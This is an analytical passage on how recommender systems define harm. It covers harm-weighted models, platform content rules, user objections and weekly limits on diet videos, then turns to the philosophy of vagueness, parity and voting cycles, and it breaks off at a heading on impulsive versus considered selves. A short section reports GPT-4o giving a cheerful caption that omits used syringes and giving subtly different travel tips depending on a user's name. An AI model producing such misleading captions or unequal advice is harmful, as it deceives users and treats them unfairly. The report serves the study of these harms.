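Chee and colleagues tested their method on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service. They chose five genres, with the 100 most-rated films and 100 users in each. They estimated the users' tastes from the ratings and simulated their later choices. They counted a film as harmful if the parental guide on IMDb, a film database, rated it "Severe" in any of five categories: sex and nudity; violence and gore; profanity; alcohol, drugs and smoking; or frightening scenes. They set the harm weight to 100. The table compares a feed designed as if tastes never changed with one designed by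 their method.

| Genre | p(click), tastes treated as fixed | p(click), new method | p(harm), tastes treated as fixed | p(harm), new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Adventure | 0.645 | 0.676 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Comedy | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Fantasy | 0.603 | 0.649 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Science fiction | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.054 | 0.037 |

The new method got more clicks in every genre and cut harm by 15 to 31 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 77%" comes from a comparison with recommending films at random, a much easier test. For fantasy films, the supposedly flawed shortcut did about as well as the new method.

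When Chee and colleagues varied λ, the weight on harm, clicks and harm hardly changed, and even with λ at zero the new method produced less harm than its rivals. So most of the gain seems to have come from planning for changes in taste, and little from λ. The simulated users followed the same equations that the method used to plan their feeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it can't show that real people behave that way.

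### What the model has to be given

The theorems hold for any H, which makes the model flexible, but a badly chosen H would not show up in the mathematics. The IMDb rule puts a film with a lot of swearing in the same set as a film with graphic torture, and it applies a guide meant for parents to viewers of every age. None of its five categories covers body image, so a gentle film that glorified extreme thinness could easily count as safe.

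Engineers can't get λ from the model either. If λ is 100, one harmful choice cancels out a hundred clicks, and lowering p(harm) by one percentage point is worth as much as raising p(click) from zero to one. The same λ has to cover bad language, for which 100 seems far too high, and a film that leads somebody to attempt suicide, for which it seems far too low.

The model also defines harm without a baseline, as the chance that a user chooses an item on a list, H. A user might watch a film in H and be no worse off, or become ill from videos that are all outside H. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only harm from engaging with problematic content already known to be harmful.

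### Other ways to fill the harmful set

A company can use its own content rules to define harm. The guidelines TikTok (2024) published in April banned videos promoting "disordered eating and dangerous weight loss behaviors", such as extreme fasting, that may create a significant and immediate risk to health. A second category, "potentially harmful weight management", covered diets, medication or exercise for rapid weight loss that may create a long-term risk. TikTok restricted those videos to adults and kept them out of its main feed. These rules are more refined than a single set of harmful videos because they separate what nobody may post from what the recommender may not promote, and they treat a fourteen-year-old differently from a woman preparing for surgery.

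Somebody still has to decide whether a diet is extreme or merely rapid. In 2025 TikTok banned the hashtag #SkinnyTok after European regulators complained. Michigan Public (2025) reported that plenty of people were still posting unhealthy advice on how to get very thin, and that it can be hard to tell this from healthy advice.

H could instead be whatever each user objects to. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, examined a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app where users can tap "Do not recommend" or "Report". They looked only at users who had objected to at least one video, and 60 per cent of those users objected to no more than about one video in a thousand. Users tended to watch as much of the videos they objected to as of the others, so watch time would not have revealed their objections.

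De Toni and colleagues use these objections to set a ceiling instead of a harm weight. A user might ask that she would object to at most 1 per cent of her recommendations. The system tries different cut-offs for the ranking score on a separate set of past users and picks one that keeps the rate of objections low enough, with a small margin for error. With 999 past users, the rate among them would have to be about 0.9 per cent or lower. When too few videos pass the cut-off, the system fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched without objecting.

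With a ceiling on harm, nobody has to decide how many clicks a harm is worth, though someone still has to choose the ceiling. The guarantee also covers the average user, not each individual. The greater difficulty, which X's penalty for likely reports shares, is that the measure counts only harms that users object to. The user in the running example never objects, so it finds no harm in her feed.

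*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) presents two datasets that define harm as unwanted exposure to sensitive topics. One combines MovieLens ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website whose users vote on 137 questions, such as whether a film shows a dead animal or someone being tortured. A warning applies if at least 75 per cent of the votes are "yes". The other dataset covers about 306,000 works of fan fiction, with 36 kinds of warning drawn from tags on the works. Kovacs and colleagues think users should be able to avoid this material if they choose, but don't want platforms to ban it, so nobody has to decide that a topic is bad for everyone.

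They also measured whether recommenders amplify sensitive topics, by comparing how common a warning is in a user's recommendations with how common it is among the works she has liked. If 20 per cent of the films she liked contain gore and 15 per cent of her recommendations do, the amplification is −25 per cent. Personalised algorithms amplified warnings less than recommending popular or random works did, and warnings were generally less common in their recommendations than in users' own histories.

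That is mildly reassuring, but the datasets don't record which topics each user wants to avoid, so the measure captures exposure without showing whether it was unwanted. In a sample of 1,000 fan-fiction readers, 73 per cent interacted more with works tagged as pornographic than with others, and most of them presumably welcomed such recommendations. The personalised film recommender was also inaccurate. Only about two in a thousand of its top-ten picks were films that the researchers had held back as ones the user liked.

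A language model can fill H as well. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, told one to act as a clinical psychologist and rate 3,882 films, from their titles, genres and synopses, for how risky or comforting they might be to someone in a suicidal crisis. It called 18 per cent of them harmful. A film's score then changes with the state of the viewer:

new score = old score − a × v × risk + b × v × comfort

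where v runs from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in extreme crisis, and a and b are weights that the researchers leave for clinicians to set. Take a film with an old score of 0.70, a risk of 0.8 and no comfort value. With a at 0.2, the setting in the main experiment, it stays at 0.70 for a stable viewer and falls to 0.54 for one in extreme crisis.

This approach comes closest to fitting the running example, because it could keep the same diet video in place for the woman awaiting surgery and lower it for the fourteen-year-old. But it works only if the app can estimate v, which means guessing at people's mental health. In the simulation, harmful films fell from 9.2 per cent of the top ten to none. That was almost bound to happen, since the simulation used the same labels to choose which films to push down and to count which were harmful. The measure of how well the ranking matched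 people's tastes fell by about a third at the highest level of vulnerability, although Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight.

### Harm that builds up over a sequence

All of these methods assign harm to single items, but the harm in the running example may come from seeing many of them. Suppose that three diet videos a week do a viewer no harm and forty do. If each video has a harm value of zero, the system misses the harm of forty, and if each has a positive value, it penalises even the first, so no value is right in both cases, however good the labels are.

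Chee and colleagues' model only partly accounts for sequences. In it, a series of recommendations can lead a user to a harmful item, but the harm occurs when she chooses that item. A year of diet videos counts as harmless if she never leaves the app.

YouTube and an advisory committee identified types of video that "may be innocuous as a single video" but could be a problem for some teenagers who see many of them. These include videos that idealise certain body weights or fitness levels, and videos that compare physical features and present some as better. YouTube now limits how often it recommends such videos to teenagers. The company said it wanted to prevent young people from forming "negative beliefs about themselves" (Euronews, 2024).

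A simple version of such a rule would set the harm at max(0, n − m), where n is the number of diet videos a user saw in a week and m is an allowance. With an allowance of three, 40 videos count as 37 units of harm and two count as none. The rule removes the need to judge whether each video is harmful, but somebody must still decide which videos belong to the same topic. A cooking video that mentions calories might or might not count as a diet video. Somebody must also decide how long a period to count over, how large the allowance should be and whether it should depend on age.

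Research inside Meta suggests that the problem is real. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reports that teenagers who said Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies saw far more posts that judged body types or touched on disordered eating. According to a Chinese-language account of the story by 段, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers, then sampled what they saw over three months. Such posts made up 10.5 per cent of what the 223 teenagers in this group saw, against 3.3 per cent for the others. The posts did not break Instagram's rules, so a harmful set based on those rules would have missed them. The researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers may have gone looking for the posts.

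Harm can also arrive late. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes systems that penalise a type of content when evidence of harm comes in and then let the penalty fade, so they promote the same content again if the same circumstances recur. The paper proposes keeping a lasting record of past harm in the part of the system that controls exposure, so that content with a bad history stays harder to spread. But its examples of delayed harm are users leaving, damage to reputation and fines from regulators, which are mostly losses to the company and would not include harm to a teenager who became ill and kept watching.

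### Harms that no item label captures

Companies increasingly put generative models, which produce text or images, inside their recommenders to caption pictures, expand searches and summarise results. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), by Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at Pinterest, describes several ways this can cause harm even if every item is acceptable or has been reviewed.

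Herlihy and colleagues describe one problem they call sanitization. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a picture of used syringes lying among rubbish and told it to be positive where possible. Its caption began "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet" and left out the syringes. Without that instruction, it described the scene accurately. Herlihy and colleagues warn that material promoting disordered eating could be sanitized in the same way. A picture urging people to starve themselves might get a cheerful caption about self-discipline, and a filter that checked only the caption would let it through. A reviewer would have to compare the caption with the picture to see the problem.

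In another test, GPT-4o responded to a search about tall women that didn't mention weight by suggesting a further search about maintaining a healthy weight. For someone recovering from an eating disorder, the harm would come from the app raising the subject at all, even if every article that came up were sensible.

The hardest case to catch involved travel tips. GPT-4o's tips for a user named Ali were to "verify" his documents and tell his bank about the trip so that it didn't freeze his accounts. Its tips for Michael were to "organize" his documents and tell his bank so that he didn't have access problems. Either set of tips would pass any review on its own, and the difference shows only when someone compares them. A set of harmful items can't include this kind of harm, because no single item is harmful on its own.

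These few examples come from older models, so they show that such harms are possible but give little evidence of how common they are. To detect sanitization, an engineer would have to check each picture together with its caption, and to detect the harm in the travel tips, they would have to compare the tips given to different users. Herlihy and colleagues also suggest letting the generative model decline a task that doesn't suit the input, and keeping an older, non-generative system as a fallback.

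### Why write it down at all

H and λ leave out a lot, but Chee and colleagues defend using them partly because their model makes decisions easier to interpret. The assumptions are written down, so people can dispute them. Since the code is public, someone who thinks that swearing should not make a film harmful can remove that category and run the experiment again, and someone who thinks 100 is the wrong weight can try 10.

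A company that builds its feed to maximise clicks and watch time makes the same choices implicitly. This is equivalent to setting λ to zero, or to including nothing in H beyond what the moderators have already removed. The company has decided, perhaps without discussing it, to give up no engagement to protect the user with the diet videos.

This is a good argument for being explicit, but publishing the numbers isn't enough. The theorem about fixed preferences means that a company could announce a harm weight of 1,000 and run the feed it would have run anyway. New weights likewise made little difference in Li and Gao's simulation of X. Outsiders would also need to know how the feed changes when H or λ changes.

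People may also argue only about the harms the model can represent. A team with a harmful set will discuss which videos belong in it, but may not ask whether forty acceptable videos in a row are a problem. That is a reason to add a rule about sequences and state its allowance as openly as λ. A doctor who thought three diet videos a week was too many for a patient could then tell the company which number to change, whereas with a feed built only on engagement, she would first have to persuade the company that it had made a decision.

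## When values give no determinate answer

Suppose a rule allows three weight-loss videos a week, and someone asks why the limit is not four. She may lack evidence. But she could have all the evidence and still find that "too many" has no exact starting point, or that the good and bad effects of a fourth video do not settle whether to allow it. She could also reach a conclusion that other people reject. These situations are easy to confuse, but they call for different responses.

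### Ignorance, vagueness, parity and disagreement

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fourteen-year-olds who see forty diet videos a week skip more meals than those who see three. That question has an answer, but nobody will know it until someone runs a trial, which would be slow and hard to get past an ethics committee.

Suppose the trial is over, and it found that the share of girls who regularly skip meals rises steadily from 4 per cent of those who see no diet videos to 12 per cent of those who see forty (these figures are invented). The risk at every dose is now known, but the curve has no step to mark where "too many" begins. Forty is too many, and if any number is too many, surely one fewer is too. Applying that reasoning thirty-nine times makes a single video too many, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the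 same reasoning seems to prove that one grain of sand is a heap. The paradox is a standard sign that a word is vague. "Harm" is vague in this way because no exact amount of misery turns a bad evening into a harm.

Body image and free choice may conflict when an adult user chooses between two feeds. The open feed shows her all the diet videos she wants. The limited feed shows at most three a week, and using it would make her feel better about her body. Even if she knew every relevant fact, she might judge that neither feed is better for her overall and that they aren't equally good. If the feeds are still comparable, they are on a par, though philosophers dispute whether parity exists.

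A doctor who says three videos and a user who says twenty might disagree because one of them hasn't seen the trial, because they draw a vague line in different places, or because they weigh health and freedom differently. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a question has no answer. People once disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, even though that question had an answer.

More research helps only when the problem is ignorance. A company can settle a vague boundary by picking a number, and it has good reason to pick a low one for children, because a limit that is slightly too strict takes away a little fun, while one that is far too loose could damage their health. If two feeds are on a par, neither more data nor a sharper definition will show which is better. If people agree on the facts and definitions but still disagree about what to do, somebody needs a fair way to decide.

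### Three views of vagueness and three kinds of feedback

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply some of these distinctions to AI. They define normative uncertainty as the unknown features of an environment that a system must learn to behave optimally, and normative indeterminacy as "the lack of prior standards or forms of consensus" for the setting where the system operates. The difference matters to engineers because a recommender cannot learn a standard that nobody has yet set, though it can in principle learn something its designers do not know.

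The definition of indeterminacy is too broad, though, because it includes mere disagreement. Parents and teenagers could disagree about diet videos even if one side were right. Indeterminacy does not require disagreement either, since everyone could agree that a question has no answer.

Dobbe and colleagues describe three views of vagueness and link each to a kind of feedback that designers might collect. One of these, epistemicism, holds that every concept has a sharp boundary, whether or not anyone knows where it is. On this view, "too many" diet videos starts at an exact number, perhaps seventeen. Dobbe and colleagues connect epistemicism with preference learning, in which a system infers what people value from their behaviour. Their example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and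 treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of evidence.

Semantic indeterminism holds that a word's boundary is only as definite as a community's agreement on how to use it. Doctors and fitness coaches could disagree about how many diet videos are "too many" without either being wrong about the world. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with research on fairness in machine learning, which has produced many competing definitions of fairness, and with feedback on whether outcomes are equitable. A team that holds this view might check whether a limit on diet videos protects boys as well as it protects girls.

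Ontic incomparabilism holds that even someone who knew everything about the universe would have no objective basis for preferring one boundary to another. Dobbe and colleagues link it to value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can rank all human values. They also link it to refusal, in which people reject a system outright. Some critics of facial recognition have done this. For the video app, refusal might mean demanding that children have no recommender at all.

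This sketch of three research communities is recognisable but weak as philosophy. The three views come from *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002), which presents them as reactions to a hard comparison, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and not as rival theories of vagueness. Epistemicists think that Mozart was more creative, that Michelangelo was, or that they were equal, even if nobody can find out which. Incomparabilists think all three claims are false. Only semantic indeterminists appeal to vagueness. They think the claims are neither true nor false because "more creative" is vague.

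The kinds of feedback do not follow from the views about vagueness either. An epistemicist could believe that more than seventeen videos is too many and still deny that watching users would reveal this, since a girl who finishes forty has not shown that forty is fine. A semantic indeterminist has good reason to study how people use the phrase "too many", which is closer to preference learning than to checking for equitable outcomes. If running the recommender and scrapping it are incomparable, that gives no more reason to scrap it than to run it. Someone who thinks the app is plainly harmful has a much better reason to refuse it, whatever she thinks about vagueness.

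Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers derived these standards from the philosophy "unreflectively", and that each kind of feedback is inadequate alone. They want developers to combine the kinds of feedback and make room for dissent, which is sensible advice and does not depend on the pairing. They also borrow parity from Chang and extend it from one person's choice to conflicts between groups. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, calls parity a lens and does not claim that it is the superior philosophical position. But if parents firmly prefer one feed and teenagers firmly prefer the other, neither group has found the feeds to be on a par, and Chang's arguments do not directly address the conflict between them.

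### The small-improvement argument

Chang's case for parity begins with an argument that the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced and Joseph Raz later used. Applied to the two feeds, it has three premises:

1. The open feed is neither better nor worse for the user than the limited feed.
2. The open feed with slightly better search is better for her than the open feed as it is.
3. The open feed with slightly better search is not better for her than the limited feed.

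Therefore the open feed is neither better than the limited one, nor worse, nor equally good. Premise 1 rules out better and worse. If the feeds were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Better search improves the open feed (premise 2) but does not make it better than the limited one (premise 3), so the original feeds were not equally good.

Chang compares a career in law with a career in philosophy. Someone who thinks neither is better would probably not change her mind if the law firm added $1,000 to the salary. A comparison has to specify a respect, such as goodness as a career. Here the respect is how good a feed is for this user, so the company's profits and her family's peace of mind don't count.

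Raz and others conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang disputes this with a second argument. Suppose the open feed gets worse for the user's body image in very small steps, until it contains only advice on starving. The limited feed is clearly better than that feed, so the two are comparable. Chang claims that a small change in a single respect cannot make comparable options incomparable. The limited feed must therefore remain comparable as the steps are reversed one at a time, back to the original open feed. If the feeds are comparable and none of the three usual relations holds, there must be a fourth, which Chang calls parity.

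The second argument is more doubtful because its repeated small steps look just like those of the sorites paradox. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that it depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang replies that comparability does not seem to come in degrees, though she is not certain that this settles the matter. An engineer does not need to resolve this dispute, since a single score misrepresents two feeds whether they are incomparable or on a par. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to make a justified choice between them, because Chang thinks such a choice requires comparable options.

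### Could it be only ignorance?

The simplest objection is that one feed is in fact better for the user, or the two are equally good, but nobody can tell which is the case. If so, premise 1 or premise 3 is false, although both seem true.

Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. You have tasted both and are the authority on how they taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. This argument is persuasive about taste but does not carry over to harm, because a user is much less of an authority on what diet videos are doing to her health than on whether she enjoys them.

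Chang imagines a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, for a post. The members read everything both have written, take advice from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. They have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a different one. Anyone who insists that they are wrong needs to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

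Another version of Chang's argument doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose the app can pay or charge the user to take the open feed. With a large enough payment, the open feed would be better for her than the limited feed, and with a large enough charge, it would be worse. Assume that a single dollar can never turn the worse option into the better one. Then at some amount in between, the open feed is neither better nor worse. The two feeds can't be equally good at that amount, because then fifty cents more would make the open feed better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse option into the better one.

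The reasoning is valid, but an epistemicist will reject the assumption. Epistemicists hold that the open feed becomes better at an exact payment, so one dollar does make the difference, although nobody can say which dollar. Many people find this as incredible as the claim that losing one hair can make a man bald, but Chang has not refuted the epistemicist view.

### Could it be only vagueness?

A more popular objection accepts that there is no hidden answer and explains the case by vagueness. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares a fixed option with a graded series of alternatives, such as an adventurous career with a series of secure ones at different salaries. The open feed with different payments forms such a series. The open feed is better at the top of the series, the limited feed is better at the bottom, and there may be a zone in the middle where neither is.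 Broome asks whether the claim that either feed is better is definitely false in that zone, as Chang and Raz think, or neither true nor false.

The argument depends on what Broome calls the collapsing principle, under which *x* is better than *y* if it is false that *y* is better than *x* and not false that *x* is better than *y*. He imagines naming a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater and not false that Exe was, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe.

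For a payment near the top edge of the zone, it is false that the limited feed is better than the open feed with that payment. If the edge is vague, it is not false that the open feed with the payment is better. But then, by the principle, it *is* better, so the edge is not vague. A zone where both claims are definitely false would therefore need perfectly sharp edges. That is hard to believe of "better", so it is more plausible that it is vague throughout the zone which feed is better.

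The collapsing principle is probably false. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* cites a counterexample by Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equal in every quality that clearly matters in a philosopher, but Alf is the better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well matters. So Beth is not the better philosopher, but it is unclear whether Alf is better or they are equal. The principle would imply that Alf is better, which seems much too hasty a conclusion.

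Elson thinks hard comparisons are cases of vagueness anyway, for a simpler reason. When options differ in several ways, we need an exchange rate between those ways, and exchange rates are often vague. He imagines a woman choosing between a cheap holiday in Florida and an expensive trip to see polar bears, with each scored as

S = αP + A

where P is how good the price is, A is how much adventure the trip offers, and α is the importance of price relative to adventure. If it is vague whether α is 0.5 or 0.6, and the bears win at one value and Florida at the other, then it is vague which holiday is better. Making the bear trip five kronor cheaper would not change that. Everyone accepts that vagueness exists, so Elson argues that those who believe in a further relation have to show why we need it. The harm weight λ is an exchange rate of the same kind, between clicks and harm.

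Chang's main reply, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, is that stipulating an answer to a hard comparison leaves a "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question of how the options compare is still open. If Jack has to classify Herbert, a borderline bald man, as "bald" or "not bald", he could flip a coin, and if Jill chose the other answer they would have nothing to argue about. But if Jack has to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip seems wrong, and he and Jill could have a real argument.

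Elson finds this incoherent because, if Jack and Jill both know that neither artist was more creative, they have nothing left to argue about. Any reason Jack has for classifying Mozart as "more creative" is a reason to think that Mozart was more creative. Chang responds that arguing over exchange rates is a normal part of ethics, and that people who weigh liberty against equality are doing more than deciding how to use the word "justice".

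The running example partly supports each side. If a company fixed "too many" at four videos for adults, few people would insist that it was really five, but if the company announced that one unit of body image was worth 1.5 units of free choice, parents would ask whether that was right. Their reaction suggests that how to weigh body image against free choice is about more than words, as Chang says. But it may show only that parents think the question has an answer, not that it lacks one in the special way that parity requires.

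In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject both incomparability and parity. They argue that if two things can be more or less good, then either one is better or they are equally good, and that the same goes for every comparative in ordinary language. They say that without this principle, several patterns of inference that seem obviously valid would fail. If they are right, there is a complete ranking of feeds from best to worst, but a company could not work out from that alone where any particular feed ranks.

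The dispute affects how much a company must explain when it sets the weight. If the exchange rate is merely vague, any value in the vague range is as good as another, and the company need only avoid values outside it. If the feeds are on a par, the company must explain more, because picking a value would not have answered the question.

### What a single number leaves out

An objective function gives every feed a number, so for any two feeds it either ranks one higher or ranks them equal. Economists call such a ranking complete, and standard utility theory takes completeness as an axiom. A complete ranking cannot represent a pair of feeds when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang pointed out in 2002 that standard utility functions may be unable to model people's preferences if parity exists. Rabinowicz makes the same point about incommensurable options in *Incommensurability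 and Vagueness*, since even numbering them from best to worst would misrepresent them.

An example with invented ratings shows how this goes wrong. Suppose researchers rate four feeds from 0 to 10 for free choice and for body image. They score each feed by adding its free choice rating to *w* times its body image rating.

| Feed | Free choice | Body image | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 1.5 | Score if *w* = 2 |
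|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Open, better search | 8.2 | 4 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| Limited | 5 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Random | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11.5 | 14 |

With *w* at 1.5, the open and limited feeds tie at 14, but the better search box then puts the open feed ahead, 14.2 to 14. By premise 3 of the small-improvement argument, such a small change should not settle a hard choice, so the tie does not represent one accurately. Every other value of *w* puts one of the two feeds ahead from the start.

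The software still has to show the user something, so some rule must pick a feed. Using a number to pick one can be harmless as long as nobody mistakes the number for a finding about what is good for her. That mistake is easy to make when a dashboard labels the open feed "better" than the limited one because of the new search box.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and refer them to people. She says that a machine may flip a coin if it faces uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but that how the options compare does not permit a coin flip when they are on a par. That is too permissive about uncertainty. If the evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that forty diet videos are worse for a girl than three, nobody should flip a coin. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume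 that two values must be equal or one must be better than the other. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a publicly funded project, led by Chang, to change how AI systems handle hard choices.

Chang holds that someone who faces options on a par can create a reason for one by committing to it. The user might decide to be a person who no longer counts calories, and that would give her a reason to take the limited feed. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that a fully autonomous robot cannot do this. A recommender also can't consult someone each time it ranks a video. In practice, people would have to make the commitment beforehand, as a setting or a policy. If a company made it for the user, that would not obviously give *her* a reason.

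### Partial orders, sets of weights and moral theories

One formal reply is to use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The simplest kind ranks one feed above another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the table, the limited feed ranks above the random one, and the open feed with better search ranks above the open feed without it. No other pair is ranked, not even the open feed and the random one. The company can drop the two lower-ranked feeds, but it must still choose between the limited feed and the open feed with better search.

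With a partial order, as with a count of the people harmed, a team can approve a series of changes that leaves users worse off. Suppose it starts with the open feed with better search, switches to the limited feed because that is no worse, and later switches to the plain open feed because that is no worse than the limited one. Each change was permissible, but users have lost the better search. Elson notes that free choice between incommensurate options allows such sequences. Chang accepts them as a drawback of being able to change direction, which is reasonable for a person deciding how to live but less so for a product team that has forgotten what it replaced. The team could prevent this by comparing each new version with every earlier one.

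The rule needs careful wording, too. It is tempting to approve any change that is better for somebody and "not worse" for everybody else. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that if some options are on a par, this rule leads in a circle. Here is an example with two users, for each of whom any open feed is on a par with any limited one, with or without better search:

| Arrangement | First user's feed | Second user's feed |
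|---|---|---|
| A | Open, better search | Limited |
| B | Open | Open, better search |
| C | Limited, better search | Open |
| D | Limited | Limited, better search |

A beats B, because the first user has better search in A and the second user's feed is not worse. By the same reasoning, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If the rule instead requires a change to be "at least as good" for everybody else, the circle disappears, but the rule then ranks none of these four arrangements, because a feed on a par with another is not at least as good as it.

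A less drastic option is to keep the scores and use a set of weights instead of one. The team ranks two feeds only if every weight in the set puts them in the same order. The open feed ranks above the random one for every *w* from 1 to 2, which the simple partial order could not establish. The open and limited feeds remain unranked even with better search, as premises 1 and 3 require. Laitinen and Sahlgren worry that parity will be especially hard to program because it is not transitive. The limited feed can be on a par with two versions of the open feed although one version is better than the other, and a set of weights easily produces that pattern.

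Somebody must still choose the set of weights, and must choose a feed when the winner depends on the weight. If the weights run only from 1 to 1.4, the open feed wins, and if they run from 1.7 to 2, the limited feed does. When the winner varies within the set, a cautious team might pick the feed whose lowest score is highest. In the table that is the open feed with better search, whose lowest score is 12.2, against 11 for the limited feed. But the team could instead have put the weight on free choice and let it run from 0.5 to 1, which covers the same exchange rates. The lowest scores would then be 8.1 for the open feed with better search and 8.5 for the limited feed, so the team would pick the limited feed.

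Another approach gives weights to moral theories. Dobbe and colleagues discuss a function that the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed for how strongly a person ought to favour an option when she is unsure which moral theory is right. In a simple version, she multiplies an option's score under each theory by how likely she thinks the theory is, and adds the results. Suppose she gives 60 per cent to a theory based on free choice, under which the open feed scores 10 and the limited feed 6. She gives 40 per cent to a theory based on health, under which they score 2 and 7. The open feed gets (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) = 6.8, and the limited feed gets (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 7) = 6.4.

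This is a sensible way to handle ignorance about ethics, but it needs a common scale across theories. If the health theory's scores ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the totals would be 7.6 and 9.2 and the limited feed would score higher, although nobody's moral views had changed. The method also gives each feed a single number again, and if the two feeds are in fact on a par, no pair of numbers would represent them correctly.

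### Three groups and three feeds

All these difficulties can arise for one person, but a group can also fail to reach an answer even when everyone in it has a clear view. Piggins and Salles (2007) distinguish indeterminacy in an individual's preferences from indeterminacy in a planner's ranking for society. Their planner feels torn between two states of affairs, but in the following case nobody needs to feel torn.

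Suppose the company asks three groups of equal size to rank the open feed, the limited feed and a chronological feed. Parents want a limit on diet videos and distrust personalised recommendations. Teenagers want to see their friends' posts first and dislike limits. Dietitians who post on the app need recommendations to reach strangers and would prefer no limit on diet videos.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
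|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Limited | Chronological | Open |
| Teenagers | Chronological | Open | Limited |
| Dietitians | Open | Limited | Chronological |

Parents and dietitians prefer the limited feed to the chronological one. Parents and teenagers prefer the chronological feed to the open one. But teenagers and dietitians prefer the open feed to the limited one. Whichever feed the company runs, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

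If the company first holds a vote between two of the feeds and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third feed always wins. For example, if the first vote is between the limited and chronological feeds, the open feed wins. An employee who knew the rankings could therefore get any result she liked by choosing the order of the votes, and could truthfully say that a majority had backed the winner in the final vote.

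Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third does not help, since each feed gets six. The tie does not mean the feeds are equally good, because adding better search to the open feed might please everyone slightly more without changing any group's ranking, and the scores would still be tied.

The company could break the circle by asking each group to rate how strongly it feels. But it would then need to know whether a parent's 9 out of 10 means the same as a teenager's, which is the problem of a common scale again. It would also need to decide whether the dietitians' income should count as much as the teenagers' health.

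The circle comes from combining the three groups' preferences, and doesn't show that the question of harm has no answer. A trial might find that the limited feed leads to fewer eating disorders than either of the others. Parents, teenagers and dietitians could accept that finding and still rank the feeds as they did before, because their rankings also reflected concerns other than illness.

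## Whether users' choices or statements can settle what harms them

The votes of the parents, teenagers and dietitians formed a cycle because all three groups had to share one feed. But a recommender can give each user a different feed, so a company could let each user's own preferences define harm for that user. A diet video would then count as harmful to exactly those users who did not want it.

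### The case for leaving it to the user

An adult is entitled to run her own life, even if she runs it badly. If the user in the running example wants to spend her evenings watching weight-loss videos, a company that hides them for her own good is treating her like a child. Philosophers call this paternalism, and anti-paternalists object to it even when it would leave the person better off.

She also knows things that the company doesn't, such as whether a surgeon has told her to lose weight, whether the videos cheer her up and what she would be doing otherwise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives a similar example about misinformation. Some people never want to see it, while others want to know what their friends and family are reading so that they can discuss it with them. Any single rule will be wrong for one of these groups.

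Users do not have to agree on how to weigh body image against free choice, because each can have the feed that suits her. Chang argues that when two options are on a par, people can create a reason for one by committing to it. If she is right, the user is the obvious person to make that commitment.

These arguments support her right to decide what she watches, but whether it harms her is a separate question. A smoker who understands the risks has a right to smoke, but cigarettes still damage his lungs. Similarly, videos can damage the user's health, which Feinberg would call a welfare interest, even if she has a right to watch them. An anti-paternalist can accept this and still say that the company must not interfere with what an adult watches. The claim that her preferences *define* harm is stronger, and its plausibility depends on which preferences count.

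### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Revealed preferences are wants inferred from what a person does, such as finishing a video. Stated preferences are what she says she wants when asked. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "reflective preferences" for those that emerge when people consider their goals and values and how they want a feed to shape their time and attention.

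A user's behavior, stated preferences and considered preferences can differ on the same day. For example, a user might finish nine out of ten diet videos and, when the app asks whether she wants more like the last one, tap "yes" because it was funny. While planning her week that Sunday evening, she might decide that she would rather spend the time on her nursing course. Survey answers may not show what people would want on reflection, although researchers often use them as the best available evidence of it.

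Anti-paternalists have most reason to defend reflective preferences, since those best express how a person wants to live, but companies have by far the most data on revealed preferences.

### An impulsive self and a considered self

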